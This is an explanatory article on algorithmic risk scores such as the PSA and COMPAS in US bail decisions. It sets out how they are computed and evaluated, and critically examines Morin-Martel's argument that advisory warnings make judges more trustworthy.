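# Algorithmic risk predictions as advice to judges: do they make judicial decisions more trustworthy?

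## Bail decisions and the risk scores judges are given

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that uses recorded facts about a defendant to score the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Courts in much of the United States give these scores to the judges who decide, within days of an arrest, whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Some courts use similar scores at sentencing and parole. The score is advice, which the judge may follow, discount or ignore. Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether judges who take such advice deserve more trust than judges who rely on their own estimate of the risk.

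### The decision at a bail hearing

Bail comes before any finding of guilt, so the court may not use it as punishment. According to the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, a policy guide from October 2026, a restriction before trial must serve a limited purpose, such as bringing the person back to court or, where the facts support it, protecting the public. Federal judges choose among four orders, listed in OpenJurist's copy of *18 USC 3142*: release on a promise to appear, release on conditions, a temporary hold while another authority deals with an earlier release or an immigration matter, and detention until trial. The conditions need only "reasonably" assure that the defendant will appear, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* explains, and a federal judge may not set a sum of money that keeps the defendant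 in jail.

State courts, which hear most criminal cases, have their own rules, and many rely on money. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, described the practice in Dane County, Wisconsin, in detail. The judicial officer there, called a commissioner, chose between two kinds of bond. With a signature bond, the defendant promised a sum but paid nothing to be released, and the county rarely collected it. With a cash bond, the defendant stayed in jail until someone paid. Wisconsin had a procedure for holding people without bond, but officials found it too burdensome to use, so a high cash bond served the same purpose. State law told commissioners to weigh the charges and possible penalty, the criminal record, any current probation or bail, and any history of flight. They could set cash bond only at the amount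 necessary to secure the defendant's appearance, though danger to the public could justify other conditions.

Each hearing took three to seven minutes. The prosecutor talked about the charge and the record, the public defender talked about the defendant's home, family and job, and the defendant usually did not speak. A commissioner heard 20 to 40 defendants' cases in an afternoon. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found similarly short hearings in four large urban courts, where the people who worked there most often said a hearing lasted five minutes, and some said 30 seconds.

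The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2022) reported that more than 60 per cent of inmates were held before trial because they could not afford bail. It listed lost housing, damage to employment, a greater likelihood of conviction and more reoffending among the consequences of detention. The best evidence on cause and effect supports part of that list. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) compared defendants assigned almost at random to stricter and more lenient bail judges. Detention raised the chance of conviction, mainly because more detained defendants pleaded guilty, and probably reduced formal employment. It had no detectable effect on later crime, contrary to the Commission's claim about reoffending. Detention also reduced missed court dates and crime before trial, so releasing every defendant would harm some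 people too.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used instrument for bail decisions. Researchers funded by the philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures finished developing it in 2013. They used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). The developers wanted a tool that needed no interview with the defendant, so court staff can fill it in from records. It does not use race or gender as inputs.

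The tool uses nine factors to produce a score for failure to appear in court, a score for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The points in the table come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports courts in using the tool. The table has eleven rows because two of the nine factors also appear in a combined form.

| Recorded fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
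|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
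| Missed court dates in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date over two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

For example, police might arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting while an earlier charge is pending. The defendant has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2. A conversion table turns this total of 4 into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For a new arrest, the defendant gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. This total of 7 converts to a score of 5. The violence total is 2, below the 4 needed for a flag. If the defendant were 23 or older, the new-arrest score would be 4.

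That is the entire calculation, and a defence lawyer could redo it by hand. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), however, courts must compute the official scores by machine, to avoid errors, and report the three results separately. One predicted outcome, a "new arrest", includes a citation or summons, and is not proof of a crime. Esthappan cites critics who object that arrest records carry the unevenness of past policing into the score.

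### From prediction to recommendation

On its own, the PSA predicts how likely an event is but does not include a recommendation about what the judge should do. A court that wants recommendations needs a second, local document, which Dane County called a decision-making framework and which is now usually called a Release Conditions Matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how a county builds one. Local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others draw a grid with the failure-to-appear score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other, then write a presumed level of release in each box. The lowest level is release with no added conditions; higher levels might include monthly check-ins, a curfew or electronic monitoring.

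The guide's matrix does not include detention. According to the guide, the law determines who is eligible for detention, and the matrix matters only after the judge has decided on release. Older frameworks also produced a recommendation about release itself, according to Greiner and colleagues' description of the system.

The scoring is the same everywhere but the grid varies by county, so two counties can make the same prediction about a defendant and recommend different things. The grid also doesn't cover everything a county cares about. By the points above, a 19-year-old with no record who is arrested for a grave violent offence scores 1 for failure to appear and 2 for a new arrest, with no violence flag. Many counties therefore add a rule that raises the release level for certain charges, whatever the scores. That rule is a policy choice, and a judge who departs from a recommendation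 may accept the prediction completely and disagree only with the policy. Greiner and colleagues found that one Dane County judge who consulted the printouts at later bail reviews did roughly this. He looked at the two scores and the records behind them, and paid little attention to the recommendation.

### COMPAS, machine learning and where courts use these tools

The best-known instrument is probably COMPAS, sold by Equivant (formerly Northpointe). It became famous when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, accused it of bias against Black defendants. COMPAS draws on a wider range of facts than the PSA. A comparison by R Street Institute (2023) lists criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation. Equivant does not disclose the specific factors, so a defendant cannot check a COMPAS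 score the way they can check a PSA score against its published points.

The PSA and COMPAS are simpler than what most readers now call "AI". *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on algorithmic advice to judges and concludes that most deployed instruments use older statistical methods. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it uses a similar weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real application of advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the output of many decision trees. Esthappan also mentions newer machine-learning tools, but the four courts in that study all used regression. A more complex model may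 not predict much better, because the instruments have so few inputs, most of them simple counts. Researchers do use machine-learning models to evaluate judges' decisions, but those models are separate from the tools judges see.

Pretrial risk assessment has spread quickly in the United States. Twelve jurisdictions used it at the turn of the century; by 2022, on figures Esthappan cites, eleven states used it statewide and 228 counties in other states had adopted it. According to a slide deck for Hawaii's legislators, *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties* (2026), 23 other states have bail laws that provide for it. One of these tools, the PSA, is used statewide in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA*. The same source lists many cities and counties that use it, including Los Angeles County and, since 2026,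 Guilford County in North Carolina. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts used it too.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, the police arrest 1,000 people, and 250 of them would be arrested again before trial if a judge released everyone. A tool sorts the 1,000 people into three risk bands.

| Risk band | People | Would have a new arrest | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
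| Low | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| Middle | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| High | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

A false positive is a restrictive decision, such as cash bail or detention, for someone who would have committed no misconduct if released. A false negative is a release followed by misconduct. If the judge detains only the high band, there are 100 false positives and 150 false negatives. Detaining the middle band as well reduces the false negatives to 60 but raises the false positives to 310. The stricter policy prevents 90 more arrests but jails 210 more people who would have committed no misconduct. Statistics cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of cut-off as a question of values.

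Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor guide because detaining only the high band gets 750 of the 1,000 cases right, and so does releasing everyone.

Researchers therefore prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the tool puts a randomly chosen person who would have a new arrest in a higher band than a randomly chosen person who would not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, pairing each of the 250 people who would have a new arrest with each of the 750 who would not gives 187,500 pairs. The tool ranks 104,600 of them correctly and ties on 55,300, for an AUC of about 0.71. A systematic review of six real pretrial instruments reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the example is near the top of that range.

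Calibration, by contrast, is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. If the tool labels the high band "50 per cent", it is well calibrated there, because 100 of the 200 people in that band would have a new arrest. Halving every percentage the tool prints would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. A tool that printed "25 per cent" for all 1,000 people would be calibrated but useless for telling them apart. The PSA prints only scores from 1 to 6, not percentages, so a judge needs local data to know what a 5 means. In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, a score of 1 corresponded to a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research warns that a county new to the tool cannot know its own rates until it has collected the data.

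### The outcomes nobody sees

The table above has a column for what everyone would have done if released. No court has that column, because real records have outcomes only for the people judges released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose the judge detains 120 of the 200 people in the high band, and 70 of them would have had a new arrest if released. Of the 80 people released, 30 have a new arrest. The true rate for the band is therefore 50 per cent, but an analyst sees only the 37.5 per cent rate among those released and may decide that the tool exaggerates the risk. The rate is lower in that group because the judge, perhaps noticing things the tool could not, detained the riskier people. The analyst cannot know how many of the detained people would have had a new arrest, so the court file is consistent with any rate for the whole band from 15 per cent, if none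 would, to 75 per cent, if all would.

The gap also makes needless detentions harder to detect than mistaken releases. A release that goes wrong produces a police report, but no event shows that a detention was needless, so no one can simply count the false positives. Validation studies have the same problem. When Severson and colleagues tested the PSA in New Mexico, they had to leave out defendants who stayed in custody throughout, so the success rates they found for each score describe only released people.

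### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions: whether a risk tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. People often treat a good AUC as a reason to give judges the tool, which conflates the three.

Their framework shows why the answers can differ. The tool uses only recorded facts, *X*, so its prediction is *f(X)*. The judge's prediction is *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is informative details outside the record, such as an expression of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's own tiredness or a defendant's manner that means nothing. The judge might predict better than the tool because of *U* or worse because of *ε*, and a respectable AUC for *f(X)* is compatible with either result.

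Suppose a judge working alone detains 200 of the 1,000, and 80 of those would have had a new arrest. The tool's high band, also 200 people, contains 100 who would have, so the tool is the better predictor by this count. Given the scores, the judge would stay at 80 by ignoring them and reach 100 by following them exactly. The judge could do better than 100 by departing from the scores only when there is a good reason in *U*, but could end up below 80 by departing because of *ε*. The count leaves out anything the judge may be weighing besides the chance of an arrest. Finding out what a court's own judges do with the scores requires comparing decisions made with and without them in cases that are otherwise alike.

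## The argument that an advisory algorithm makes judges more trustworthy

The usual argument for giving judges risk scores is that judges will make fewer mistakes. In *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness* (2023), the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel goes further and argues that a judge who takes advice from the right kind of algorithm becomes more worthy of a defendant's trust. He wants more than accuracy because he accepts a theory that the way a court reaches a decision matters in its own right.

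### The relational theory of procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness of the way officials reach a decision, whether or not the decision is right. Some philosophers think procedures matter only because good ones produce correct results. John Rawls held that criminal trials are just if their procedures lead to the right verdict most of the time. Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron disagree. They think a court that convicted someone without a hearing would wrong that person even if the guilt were certain, because it would fail to treat the person as someone who can reason and explain themselves. *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021) describes both positions and presents an alternative, the relational theory. This theory also values respect, but gives more weight to people's social relationships and to the damage that unfair treatment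 can do to their standing and self-respect.

The theory draws on social psychology. When researchers ask people whether an authority treated them fairly, the answers depend mostly on four criteria:

- Respect: officials treated them with dignity.
- Trustworthiness: they could trust officials to behave fairly, both in this decision and in later dealings with them or their group.
- Neutrality: officials were even-handed, with no bias against them personally or against their group.
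- Voice: they had a chance to take part and give their side.

The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* gives judges the same four elements as guidance. Psychologists usually explain why these elements matter with Tom Tyler and Allan Lind's group value model, in which people take their treatment by an authority as a sign of whether they count as members of the group. Meyerson and colleagues report that fair treatment can matter to people as much as the outcome, and that people who experience it are more willing to accept a loss and obey the law.

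The criteria are connected, as Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) found using an earlier list of three: recognition of a person's status, trust in the authority's benevolence, and neutrality. In one study, students from the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a conflict they had been in. In another, American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary dispute. In both, having a say seemed to make a procedure feel fair largely through its effect on these three criteria. None of the students was facing jail, but if the finding holds in court, defendants gain little from speaking when they conclude that the judge had no interest in the answer.

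All of this research is about whether people see judges as trustworthy. A charming judge could seem trustworthy and still make careless decisions. Morin-Martel therefore needs to explain what actually makes a judge trustworthy, and to give a reason to think that defendants would notice.

### What it takes to be trustworthy

He takes that account from "Trustworthiness", a 2012 article by the philosopher Karen Jones. In a draft of the article, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones separates trust from reliance. People can rely on things such as embankments and other people's habits, but only a being that can recognise someone else's dependence and respond to it can be trustworthy. In Jones's sense, therefore, a judge can be trustworthy, while a risk assessment instrument can only be reliable or unreliable.

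According to Jones, counting on someone means making plans that depend on an expectation about them, and being worse off if that expectation is false. People sometimes have no choice but to do this even when they have grave doubts, and a defendant at a bail hearing is in roughly that position.

Jones then defines trustworthiness as a relation with three places: two people, A and B, and a domain, D. B is trustworthy towards A in D if and only if:

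- B is competent in D; and
- if A were to count on B in D, B would treat that fact as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on.

A compelling reason is hard to outweigh, but something more important can still override it. The second condition also excludes some motives. Someone who does what you expect only because they fear your retaliation is not trustworthy towards you, because they would stop caring about your expectations if the threat were gone. Similarly, a judge who handled cases carefully only to avoid bad headlines would not be trustworthy towards defendants, however good the decisions were.

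Morin-Martel makes A the defendant, B the judge and D the bail decision. The defendant counts on the judge to assess the case fairly and not to order detention without good reason. Defendants cannot reasonably count on release in all circumstances, because the judge must also be trustworthy towards the rest of the public. To be fair, the judge has to consider what jail would do to the defendant as well as risk, so a judge who simply followed a risk score would let the defendant down. Competence, on this reading, means applying the right legal standards consistently, so a judge who released the right person by rolling dice would not be competent.

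Jones also describes a more demanding ideal, rich trustworthiness. Richly trustworthy people know the limits of their competence and signal accurately what others can and cannot rely on them for. Morin-Martel gives the example of a neighbour who wants help with the grammar of a résumé in Romanian. Someone whose Romanian is weak should admit it. But someone who claimed to be incompetent at every request would also fall short, because Jones's ideal rules out hiding real abilities as well as claiming false ones.

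### The judge assistance system

Morin-Martel's proposed tool, the judge assistance system, adapts an idea from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared a machine-learning algorithm with New York City's bail judges. They suggested alerting a judge who is about to release a high-risk defendant, much as a car warns a driver who drifts out of the lane. On its own, such an alert could only lead to more detention. Morin-Martel therefore adds an alert for when a judge is about to detain someone whose predicted risk is very low. Otherwise the system produces no output, and the judge always makes the final decision.

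This differs from the way courts use the PSA, which gives the judge scores for every defendant. A judge using the assistance system would have to form a view of the case before learning whether the algorithm's output conflicted with it.

Morin-Martel leaves open how strong the conflict must be to trigger a warning, and the system's effects depend heavily on that threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical defendants, the judge would release 80 people from the high band, 30 of whom would have a new arrest. Suppose the judge would also detain 30 of the 500 people in the low band, 4 of whom would have had a new arrest if released. A system that warned about every such decision would produce 110 warnings.

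| Judge's intended decision | Warnings | Would have a new arrest if released | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from the high band | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Detention from the low band | 30 | 4 | 26 |

Most of the warnings about releases concern people who would have caused no trouble. A judge who reversed every flagged decision would prevent 30 arrests and allow 4 others, while jailing 50 people needlessly and sparing 26 from needless jail. The number of people in detention would rise by 50, even though some of the warnings are about people the judge had detained. Stricter thresholds would produce fewer warnings, and probably better ones. At any threshold, the judge has to treat a warning as a reason to reconsider the case, and should leave some of the original decisions unchanged.

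Morin-Martel concedes that a judge has no quick way to check a risk prediction, whereas a driver who gets a warning can glance at the road to see whether the danger is real.

### The steps of the argument

The argument for actual and rich trustworthiness can now be set out in full. Steps 6 and 9 are its conclusions.

1. A defendant counts on the judge to assess the case fairly and not to order detention without good reason.
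2. To be trustworthy towards the defendant, the judge must treat this as a compelling reason and must be competent at bail decisions.
3. Competence at bail decisions includes giving statistical facts about risk their proper weight.
4. Judges working alone often give those facts too little weight and give vivid but uninformative details too much.
5. Warnings from an accurate judge assistance system would lead judges to correct some of these mistakes, while leaving them free to weigh everything else.
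6. Judges who use the system would therefore be more competent, which increases their actual trustworthiness.
7. Rich trustworthiness requires people to know the limits of their competence and to signal them accurately.
8. Some judge must decide each bail case, but by using the system judges can acknowledge a limit on their competence and compensate for it.
9. Judges who use the system would therefore also show rich trustworthiness.

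Morin-Martel also claims that defendants and the public would come to see these judges as trustworthy if courts could show that the system was accurate.

Step 4 relies on research into base-rate neglect, the tendency to overlook how common something is in a group when a striking detail about an individual is available. In the low-risk band above, 60 of 500 people, or 12 per cent, would have a new arrest. Suppose 24 of those 60 avoid eye contact with the judge, as do 88 of the other 440, which makes the behaviour twice as common in the first group. Of the 112 people who avoid eye contact, 24, or about 21 per cent, would have a new arrest. The detail should therefore raise the estimate from 12 to about 21 per cent, but a judge who reacted to it and forgot the 12 per cent could easily imagine a much higher risk. If the behaviour were equally common in both groups, it should not change the estimate.

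Morin-Martel cites research suggesting that judges are not much better than ordinary citizens at avoiding this mistake. He also mentions a famous study in which Israeli judges granted parole less often just before lunch. He acknowledges doubts about whether hunger was the cause, but the argument does not depend on this study.

The warning is supposed to help by making the judge stop and think. A judge who was about to detain a low-risk defendant would ask what the decision was based on, and might realise that it was the defendant's appearance or manner. This modest role for the algorithm makes step 5 more plausible. But there may be other ways to get the same benefit. Morin-Martel notes that judges might predict as well as an algorithm if they saw only the limited information it uses, though no one has properly tested this. A court that tried it would have to keep the judge from seeing or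 hearing the defendant, which would considerably reduce the defendant's voice.

For steps 7 to 9, Morin-Martel compares the judge to an eye surgeon. No one would trust a surgeon to operate without the technology that reduces human error, and a surgeon who offered to do so would be misrepresenting how well they can operate without it. In his view, judges who insist on estimating risk unaided similarly misrepresent their ability. Judges must first acknowledge this limit, which leads them to adopt the system, and the system then improves their competence.

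The comparison is weaker than it looks. A surgeon's patients generally know that the surgeon uses instruments, and can ask about them. Jones says that signalling requires an understanding of what the other person will take as a signal. If only the judge sees the warning, the defendant learns nothing from it about the judge's limits. And if a statute requires every judge to use the system, its use reflects the legislature's view of judges' predictions, and an individual judge might comply while privately thinking the system useless.

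Step 8 also assumes that the judge in question really has the limit. A judge who predicted better than the algorithm would give a misleading signal by deferring to it, like the neighbour who speaks good Romanian and denies it. Rich trustworthiness might require that judge to explain why the warnings deserve little weight.

### Relying on a tool the judge does not understand

One objection is that judges cannot become more trustworthy by relying on something they do not understand. This objection is weak against the PSA, because anyone can add up its points. It is stronger against the kind of algorithm Morin-Martel has in mind, which combines so many decision trees that people cannot easily follow how it reaches a result.

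Morin-Martel replies that judges already depend on methods they only partly understand, such as DNA and fingerprint analysis. A critic could answer that a laboratory instrument supplies a measurement, while the assistance system gives the judge a reason to abandon a decision. Morin-Martel grants this for the sake of argument and points out that judges also accept testimony from experts whose reasoning they cannot fully follow. When experts disagree, the judge has to choose between them with the same incomplete understanding. He argues that in all these cases the judge still decides with better information than before.

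Morin-Martel accepts that lawyers can cross-examine an expert but can hardly do this with an algorithm. He points out, though, that cross-examination on a technical subject needs other experts, so the judge faces the same problem again. He also accepts that experts can explain their reasoning, debate with colleagues and face legal consequences for serious misconduct, none of which is true of current black-box algorithms. He answers that algorithms need different safeguards, chiefly frequent audits by institutions accountable for the system's errors.

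This answer meets part of the objection by showing that trustworthy judging cannot require full understanding, since no judge could have it. But audits and cross-examination find different kinds of error. An audit can establish that warnings are usually right, but it is unlikely to reveal, in time for a hearing, that this defendant's file contains someone else's conviction. A defence lawyer who heard the basis for the warning might spot the mistake at once. The system's timing makes the mistake harder to catch, because an expert testifies before the judge decides, while the warning arrives once the judge has a decision in mind. Unless the judge discloses the warning and lets the lawyers respond, the defendant could lose a release that the judge had been about to grant and never learn why.

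The paper seems to have drawn no full-length published reply, but other philosophers have raised related worries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) argue that a judge's standing depends on giving reasons, and that opaque tools weaken this role. They admit that courts already tolerate some opacity, since juries deliberate in secret and judges do not explain every ruling. But in those cases, they argue, people have grounds to trust the procedure and can identify who is responsible for the decision. The point about responsibility counts less against a system that only advises, since the judge remains responsible. The point about reasons is stronger, because a judge who switched from release to detention after a warning could tell the defendant that the predicted risk was high, but perhaps not why it was high.

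Tamez and Symons also compare the tool with a trusted colleague. A colleague who thinks you are wrong will argue with you, and you will feel some pressure to answer. They call this "collegial pushback" and doubt that an algorithm can provide it, so a judge may ignore the advice. Morin-Martel's system tries to provide something close to pushback by warning the judge only when its prediction conflicts with the judge's decision. He would attach an explanation from a second algorithm, listing the factors that seemed to drive the prediction. The judge could consider those factors, but still couldn't question the system as one would a colleague.

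Tamez and Symons do not want to ban these tools, but they think the present benefits are too small to justify the harm to the judiciary's standing. They offer no measurements of those benefits. If the tools prevented many needless detentions, the defendants who avoided detention would have good reason to think the benefits justified the harm.

### Whose competence is it?

Step 6 attributes the improvement to the judge, but the judge's own ability to predict may be no better than before. If so, the judge would predict just as poorly as before whenever the system was down. It is therefore unclear whether a judge can become competent by relying on an accurate tool.

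In most professions, competence includes using tools properly, so a surgeon who operates well with a microscope is a competent surgeon. The equivalent skill for a judge is knowing when to change a decision because of a warning and when the warning has missed something important. A judge who has that skill is more competent with the system than without it, but if a judge always follows the warning, the decisions reflect the system's competence rather than the judge's.

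Much of the improvement also depends on people other than the judge. Someone has to choose the algorithm, keep the records accurate and notice when the predictions deteriorate. If the court bought a worse product, the judge's decisions could get worse even if the judge did not change. It therefore seems more accurate to credit part of the gain to the court. Morin-Martel's argument is compatible with this, since he mentions an extension of rich trustworthiness to institutions, and Jones herself says that certification boards and watchdogs can support people's competence and their knowledge of its limits. The distinction may matter less to defendants on the day of the hearing than when something goes wrong and they want to know whom to blame.

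The system also does not directly help judges meet Jones's second condition, that the judge must respond to the defendant's dependence. It could even do harm if a judge follows its warnings because a detention that the algorithm supported is easy to defend in public. That judge's predictions might improve, but the motive would be self-protection, which is too similar to the fear in Jones's example to count as trustworthiness.

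Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives another reason to care about the judge's attitude. Susienka argues that when a decision can change someone's life, they deserve a human decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake and takes responsibility for the decision. A computer's decision would deny them this form of respect even if it were accurate. The argument is about handing decisions over to AI, so it would apply to a judge who in practice let the algorithm decide, but it does not apply directly to one who receives occasional warnings. Susienka observes that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, has often become more than the supplement its makers intended.

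### Good prediction and good judging

A judge with a perfect prediction would still have to decide what to do. Suppose a defendant has a 40 per cent chance of missing court and is the only carer for two small children. Two judges who agree completely on that figure might still decide differently, one ordering detention because of the risk and the other ordering release because of the children.

This is a problem for the assistance system because it compares a prediction with a decision. It could warn the second judge, who made no mistake about the risk but weighed it against something the algorithm does not consider. Morin-Martel wants judges to consider such things and leaves them free to disregard the warning, but some warnings will still put pressure on judges who have made no error. A different design could ask judges to estimate the risk themselves and warn them only when their estimate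 was far from the algorithm's.

Jones's definition is of limited help here, because several decisions may be consistent with a fair assessment. Shemmer (2024) argues in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* that theories of trustworthiness in general do not adequately explain what trustworthiness requires when the trusted person has discretion. Bail judges have a great deal of discretion. Better predictions would rule out some choices as unreasonable, but would often leave more than one reasonable option.

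Different people count on a judge for different things. Jones gives the example of a spy whom two opposing armies are counting on, and who cannot be trustworthy towards both. A judge faces a milder conflict, because the public wants protection from crime and the defendant wants to go home. In the worked example, warnings about low-risk detentions would clearly benefit defendants by sparing 26 people from needless jail. Warnings about high-risk releases would mainly protect the public, and a judge who followed them all would needlessly jail 50 people. Morin-Martel could answer that a high risk is a good reason for detention, so the judge has not let these defendants down. That depends on whether a 37.5 per cent chance of a new arrest is high enough to justify jailing someone. His claim that the system makes judges more trustworthy towards defendants is therefore stronger for the warnings about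 low-risk detentions.

Making judges more competent can also conflict with giving defendants a voice. Morin-Martel insists that the hearing must remain and that the algorithm must not become the main influence on the result, because defendants would otherwise have no meaningful say. But the system works by encouraging judges to give less weight to some of what they see and hear. He admits that it could lead a judge to discount a very persuasive defendant, who might reasonably find this disrespectful. In other cases it might weaken the effect of a prejudice that was itself disrespectful. The two aims are compatible if the hearing brings out things that should count, such as errors in the record, hardship, or facts that bear on the risk, but they conflict if judges respond to a warning by discounting everything the defendant said.

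### What the argument needs from the facts

Philosophy alone cannot show that any real court would become more trustworthy by adopting such a system. The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The tool must predict misconduct better than the judges who would use it. An advantage over the average judge in one city does not guarantee an advantage over a particular judge in another.
2. Judges must heed the tool when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. They do not know in advance which warnings are which, so they need information of their own that is worth acting on.
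3. The hearing must still count. What the defendant and the lawyers say must be able to change the decision, including after a warning.
4. Someone must monitor the tool's accuracy once courts are using it. Defendants' behaviour changes over time, and a system that was accurate when the court bought it may not remain so.

Morin-Martel originally left the monitoring to audits within the courts. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) later argue in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* that ethical principles for AI need the backing of legally binding rules to be effective, which suggests that good intentions would not be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether you can genuinely trust someone whom you monitor too closely. On Jones's account, this concern does not apply to the algorithm, at least, because people can only rely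 on an algorithm rather than trust it, and checking whether it works is an ordinary part of relying on it.

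## Whether algorithms predict misconduct better than judges do

Morin-Martel's argument first requires an algorithm that predicts misconduct better than the judges who would use it. The best evidence that one is possible comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City court records and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. No court uses this algorithm, but Morin-Martel relies on it because he considers COMPAS too inaccurate and too biased to support his case.

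### The New York City study

The researchers used 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants. The algorithm's inputs were the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and any earlier missed court dates. The researchers left out race and all other demographic information except age.

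The researchers used gradient boosted trees, a method that starts with a single decision tree. The tree sorts defendants by a series of simple questions, such as whether they have missed court before and whether they are under 25, and estimates a risk for each resulting group. One tree makes many mistakes, so the computer builds a second that concentrates on the cases the first predicted worst, then a third, and so on, before combining the results. The PSA mostly adds up separate facts, while a large set of trees can also account for combinations of facts, such as a type of charge that matters only for older defendants with long records. The researchers also tried logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, but Morin-Martel reports that the trees did significantly better.

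An algorithm can look accurate just because it has learned chance patterns in its training data. The researchers therefore tested it on cases it had not been trained on, and set aside 203,338 cases for a final check.

A simulated policy ranked defendants by predicted risk and released everyone below a cut-off. With a cut-off that jailed as many people as the judges had, crime fell by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent. With a cut-off that left crime unchanged, the number of people jailed fell by 18.5 to 41.9 per cent.

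The word "crime" is misleading in the headline figures because it mostly means missed court dates. A 24.7 per cent reduction in crime therefore does not mean a quarter fewer robberies, although the researchers did find reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime.

Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whose predicted risk was in the top 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent missed court and 62.7 per cent had a new arrest; some did both. The selective labels problem does not weaken this finding, because these are recorded outcomes for people who were released. If the judges had detained the most dangerous members of the group, the risk for the whole group would be even higher than among those released.

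The stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, although one would expect them to jail the same people as a lenient judge, plus the next riskiest. So the problem was not simply that some judges were lenient.

### How lenient judges help with the missing outcomes

The simulated policy jails some people whom the judges released, and their outcomes are known. But it also releases some people whom the judges jailed, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown, which is the selective labels problem. The researchers could not assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same charge, age and record, because the judges may have noticed warning signs that are missing from the data.

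Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges in New York, which assigns cases more or less at random among judges working in the same courtroom and shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants, and 180 of those miss court. Strict judges release 800 of a similar 1,000, and 150 miss court. The researchers can start with the 900 defendants the lenient judges released and have the algorithm choose the 100 riskiest to jail. If 50 of those 100 missed court, then 130 of the remaining 800 did. Following the algorithm would therefore jail as many people as the strict judges did, but 20 fewer defendants would miss court.

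This calculation doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, but it can't show what would happen if a court released the 100 people whom even the lenient judges jailed. For defendants like these, the researchers tried various assumptions, some very pessimistic, so they give their results as ranges. The estimates of how many fewer people a court could jail depend most on these assumptions, because jailing fewer people means releasing some whom the judges jailed.

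### Mistakes or different priorities?

The comparison is also difficult because court records contain a judge's decision but not the prediction behind it. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old with a 45 per cent chance of missing court, because jail would cost the teenager a first job, and detains a 40-year-old with a 35 per cent chance. If we look only at missed court dates, the judge seems to have ranked the two defendants in the wrong order, but the judge might have estimated both risks perfectly. This is called the omitted payoffs problem, in which a comparison treats judges as if they had one goal when they may have several.

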